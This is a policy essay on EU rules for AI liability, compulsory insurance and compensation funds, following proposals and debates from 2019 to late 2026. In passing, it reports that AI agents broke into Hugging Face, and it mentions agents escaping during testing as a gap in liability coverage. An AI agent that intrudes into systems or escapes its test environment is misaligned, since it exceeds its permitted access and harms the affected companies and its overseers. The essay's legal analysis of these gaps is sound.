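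The Expert Group handled unforeseeable failures through liability law instead. Operators of risky technologies would be strictly liable, and producers could not defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered a defect at the time. Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that imposing strict liability on all AI would stifle innovation. This objection applies less to the Expert Group's proposal, which did not impose strict liability on operators of low-risk technology. But a guarantee scheme could still help someone harmed by low-risk software that was not legally defective and that everyone had used carefully, who would receive nothing under Finding 34.

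Bertolini and Episcopo also want funds to do more, but their reason is that insurers may be unable to cover a new technology. They suggest that a no-fault fund could then be more efficient than compulsory insurance. Taxes or public subsidies could finance it where a fundamental right is at stake, for example if people with disabilities depend on a technology whose risks are hard to manage. Alternatively, private first-party insurance could finance it, or the legislator could combine the fund with caps on liability. Bertolini and Episcopo also expect a fund to reduce litigation over small claims, which victims might otherwise not bring.

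The Expert Group addressed the shortage of insurance by suggesting liability caps and other forms of financial security. Bertolini and Episcopo describe the report as recommending compensation funds only for damage caused by unidentified or uninsured parties, which omits the no-fault scheme for victims of cybercrime.

Their criticism is still largely right, because the cybercrime scheme doesn't address missing insurance. The Expert Group recommended a fund only where insurance is compulsory, and advised against making insurance compulsory where nobody sells it. Someone injured by a robot too new to insure may therefore have no insurer or fund to claim from.

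### The effect on care

Broad compensation funds can make accidents more likely. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that no-fault schemes encourage carelessness and, because funding is limited, typically pay only part of the loss. A scheme can reduce payments according to how the accident happened, or recover money from whoever caused it, but both require an investigation, which makes the scheme slower and more expensive to run.

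In the earlier example, an operator with €200,000 in assets can halve the risk of a €2 million accident for €500 a year. If a tax-funded scheme pays every victim and he never owes it money, he has no financial reason to take even an €80 precaution. A flat contribution would not change this, just as a flat insurance premium does not. He would spend the €500 only if doing so reduced his contribution by more than €500.

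Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour such contributions, which depend on each company's risk. But the fund would then need to know, as an insurer would, how likely accidents are and whether operators are careful. If insurers have stayed away because they lack this information, the fund will probably lack it too. The problem is worse for a fund meant to cover unforeseeable harm, because it can estimate what a broken hip costs but not how often a robot will break one in a way nobody has thought of.

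A public fund can start without accurate prices because taxpayers cover any pricing mistakes. This may be worthwhile for a few years if the technology is valuable and the fund collects accident data that insurers can later use. The narrower fund in finding 34 weakens incentives less because it can recover its payouts from an uninsured operator, although it will often recover little from one with only €200,000.

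## What legislators and insurers did next, 2020 to 2026

The European Parliament took up compulsory insurance within a year and went further than the Expert Group. On 20 October 2020, it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution with a draft regulation attached. According to Parliament's summary, 626 members voted for it, 25 voted against and 40 abstained. Like the 2017 resolution, it only asked the Commission to propose a law.

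The draft made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them all to hold liability insurance, with the Motor Insurance Directive as the precedent. An annex would list the high-risk systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. Operators of other AI systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they had been careful.

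Under Article 4(4), the frontend operator must insure the operation of the system and the backend operator must insure its services. Both policies must match the compensation the draft provides for. Operators who already have sufficient compulsory cover, such as motor insurance, need not buy more. "Voluntary corporate insurance funds" also count if they are large enough. The draft does not define these funds, but a wealthy company could perhaps have used its own reserves.

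Article 5 caps compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. If one accident harms several people, they share these amounts. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a queue at a bus stop and injures ten people, who each lose €500,000. Their losses total €5 million, so the €2 million cap would cover 40%, or €200,000 each. The minimum cover for a car accident, €6.45 million, would pay all of them in full.

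The preamble justifies the low ceiling by saying that the regulation concerns harm to a single person, which is hard to reconcile with making ten people share that ceiling. The Expert Group had wanted victims to keep their fault claims for losses above any cap. The draft preserves claims under contract, product liability and several other bodies of law, but does not list ordinary fault claims, so it is unclear whether the ten could recover the rest of their losses even if the operator had been careless.

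Parliament also opposed an EU compensation mechanism "funded with public money" to fill gaps in insurance. However, the preamble encouraged member states to set up temporary funds in exceptional cases, such as a mass accident far above the caps, or harm from a system that was uninsured because it was not yet on the list. Such a fund might have helped the people at the bus stop. It would not obviously have helped someone hit by a robot whose operator had ignored the duty to insure, or by a robot that nobody could identify, which were the two cases for which the Expert Group had most clearly recommended a fund.

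The draft omitted most of the conditions in finding 33. The duty to insure applied whether or not an operator could pay victims without insurance, and the draft did not require anyone to check that insurers were selling cover. Parliament acknowledged that a lack of data made new insurance policies difficult to develop, and asked the Commission to work with insurers on this. But whatever the results of that work, an addition to the list would take effect after six months, and by then the operator of a newly listed robot would have to find an insurer or stop using it. Article 4(4) also did not give victims a right to claim directly against the insurer.

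### High risk and the risk of insolvency

Faure and Li (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* that Parliament used the wrong test for requiring insurance. The main reason to require it is that a liable person may be unable to pay, and a high-risk system does not necessarily create that problem. Their example is AI used in recruitment. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, classed such systems as high-risk because they can harm people's dignity, but a biased hiring program is unlikely to bankrupt the employer.

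Recruitment software, the example here, comes from the AI Act's list. It might not have met the definition of high risk in Parliament's 2020 draft, which emphasised harm that affects people at random. But the objection also applies to machines that clearly would have met it, such as the wealthy firm's automated cars.

Faure and Li also imagine a restaurant robot that spills food on a guest. If it only ruins her expensive dress, the owner can probably pay. If it burns several guests, the claims could be enormous. The case for insurance therefore depends on the worst plausible accident and on the owner's assets, which a list of machines doesn't show.

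Faure and Li recommend a duty to provide financial security in any suitable form. They warn that insurers become "de facto licensors of AI" if the law accepts only insurance, a point Faure had made earlier about mandates in general. International conventions on nuclear and environmental accidents generally accept other guarantees too. BP had no insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid vast claims from its own resources. Hospitals often share malpractice risks among themselves, and Faure and Li think this might suit diagnostic AI better than ordinary insurance, since hospitals can monitor one another.

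Their complaint that European policy documents consider only insurance fits Parliament's draft better than it fits the 2019 report, which had mentioned other financial securities and self-insurance. They approve of finding 33, writing that the Expert Group "correctly" limited compulsory insurance to high risks combined with a danger of insolvency. In a footnote, however, they say the report suggested strict liability with compulsory insurance, and they omit these conditions.

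Faure and Li would also place the duty to insure on one party for each activity. Parliament's draft required both operators to insure and made them jointly liable, so each might pay to insure against the same accident. Faure and Li take motor law as their model, which attaches one policy to each car, and conclude that victims of automated cars already have no problem getting compensation. That is too optimistic for countries such as Malta, where traffic liability generally depends on fault.

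They see no need to cap liability when insurance is compulsory, because the law can limit the required cover and leave liability unlimited. In the bus stop case, the insurer would then pay €2 million and the operator would still owe the other €3 million. The victims might never collect all of that, but an operator with money would have a reason to be careful.

### What insurers wanted

Insurers opposed the mandate. Visser (2022), in *Same again*, an article in Insurance Europe's annual report, listed the minimum conditions for compulsory insurance. Insurers need enough data to estimate the frequency and size of claims, and the risks have to be similar. Several insurers must want to offer cover, to ensure competition and enough capacity, and reinsurers must be willing to cover part of the largest risks. Visser argued that AI did not meet these conditions because its uses vary so much, and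 that sectoral law already required insurance for cars and aircraft, including those that use AI.

Insurance Europe's *Key messages on the EC proposal on AILD* also objects that the authorities would struggle to find the people who had to insure. Motor insurance relies on vehicle registers, but no obvious register shows who operates an AI system. The register of advanced robots that Parliament suggested in 2017 would have helped, but only with physical machines.

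The federation also warned that policyholders would take fewer precautions if they expected an insurer to pay. The same is true of voluntary insurance, which insurers already sell widely. Insurers' objection to losing "contractual freedom" is partly self-interested, since a mandate might stop them from refusing customers or excluding risks. But compulsory insurance would also have brought them customers, which makes their doubts about the data more credible.

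### The directive that postponed the question

The European Commission responded to Parliament on 28 September 2022 with a much more cautious proposal, the *AI Liability Directive*. It considered combining strict liability with compulsory insurance for AI uses that have a particular risk profile. In a public consultation that drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported this, but most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate.

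The Commission decided to begin with rules on evidence. Courts could order companies to disclose information about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If a victim proved that someone had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could presume that the breach had caused the system's harmful output. For example, if a pedestrian showed that an operator had let a delivery robot leave its permitted area, he might not have to explain how this made the software steer into him. He would still have to prove fault, and the directive did not require the operator to carry insurance.

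The directive mentioned compulsory insurance only in its plans for a later review. Article 5(2) required the Commission to evaluate whether strict liability was appropriate for operators of certain AI systems and whether insurance was needed. Under Recital 31, which referred to "mandatory insurance", the review was to consider what solutions the insurance market had developed. The Expert Group had similarly advised investigating before requiring anything. But the review was due five years after the end of a two-year period for national legislation, so an insurance requirement was unlikely until seven years after the directive. Insurance Europe opposed even the possibility of a later requirement.

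The directive never became law, so the planned review of compulsory insurance was dropped too. The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. The announcement followed a speech in Paris in which the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation, but the proposal had already been in difficulty. Parliament was divided. Its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a timeline of the proposal. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, as reported in EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

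### Product liability from December 2026

A companion proposal did become law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). It does not require producers to carry insurance.

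Article 8(5) of the directive says that member states may use existing national compensation schemes for particular sectors, or create new ones, to compensate victims of defective products. This applies when victims cannot obtain compensation because no company is liable under the directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. The schemes should preferably not depend on public revenue, a preference similar to Parliament's position in 2020.

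Suppose a smart kettle with defective software burns its owner, and the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. A national scheme under Article 8(5) could compensate her, as finding 34 would have allowed. The article is broader than that finding because it also covers people who have no claim against any company. The product must still be defective, and the directive does not require countries to set up a scheme. A recital in the text published by the Council of the EU also allows for compensation schemes outside liability law, and mentions national schemes for medicines that cause harm without being defective.

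### The argument in October 2026

Some members of Parliament did not accept the withdrawal. Axel Voss, the German conservative behind the 2020 resolution, and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei wrote to the Commission proposing an updated directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The dispute came up again on 22 October 2026 in a plenary debate on global AI governance.

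AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had given the dispute over AI liability rules new urgency. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that summer. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should answer for harm as the charger's manufacturer would. She wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI.

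Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, and accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet. She worried that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but that national governments had shown "big reluctance". He also pointed to the AI Act and the new product liability rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

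The existing laws leave more of a gap than Kokalari and Síkela suggested. Benifei noted in an interview that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. The new product liability directive compensates only natural persons, so a hacked company cannot use it. It also applies only once a product is on the market or in service, so it may not cover an agent that escapes during a test. Van Sparrentak's comparison with a charger fits a consumer injured by a finished product fairly well, but it does not fit the Hugging Face case.

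Neither Soares nor Stanciuc reports anyone asking for compulsory insurance. Voss came closest to a new international scheme, proposing inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, mandatory testing before release and liability requirements. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, an aide to Voss had earlier accepted that the directive would probably mean companies need insurance, but the aide was predicting how companies would respond to liability. Reviving the 2022 text would not create a duty to insure either, and would at most bring back the review.

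### What insurers will cover

The Expert Group had warned that insurers might decline to cover a technology they had too little experience with. In 2022, however, Visser wrote that ordinary company policies generally cover every risk they do not expressly exclude, including those from products with new technologies.

Insurers have since begun writing exclusions for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

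A small market for AI insurance has developed. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. An insurer can price such a policy if it can test the tool's accuracy beforehand, but it is harder to test for everything an agent might do with access to a company's computers.

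The report's warning therefore looks partly right. A general insurance mandate in 2026 would probably not have amounted to an outright ban on AI, but many operators would have depended on a few specialist insurers, as Faure and Li feared.

Driverless cars are much easier to insure. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports in its own published analyses that its driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. A motor insurer can compare these analyses with the claims it receives. But the EU already requires car insurance, so a new mandate would change little for driverless cars, the technology that best meets the insurers' conditions.

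AI agents have no record comparable to that of cars. Insurers can use miles driven as a rough measure of a car's exposure to accidents, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent. Developers also replace their models so often that last year's claims may be of little use in estimating this year's risk.

Agents can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing €2 million of harm. If their accidents are independent, an insurer that charges each company €2,000 collects €2 million a year and pays about one claim. If they all use the same model and one fault would affect every copy, the average cost is still €2 million a year, but it comes as a single €2 billion loss about once in a thousand years. An insurer would need far more capital to cover that. A faulty update could also make a whole fleet of cars fail at once, and Waymo's good record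 so far cannot rule this out.

### Proposals for catastrophic losses

The Expert Group had cited American nuclear insurance as a possible model for covering catastrophes, and Cristian Trout applied it to AI in two 2024 papers. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes that only the developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a limit, and that they should have to insure that liability. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover losses too large for private insurers. Developers would pay fees based on experts' estimates of the risk each creates, since there are no past AI catastrophes to calculate from.

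AI companies would find it harder than nuclear operators to share losses within their industry. The American nuclear scheme spreads about $15 billion over roughly 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If five of them had to cover the same total, each would owe $3 billion after an accident, and the company that caused it might be unable to pay its share.
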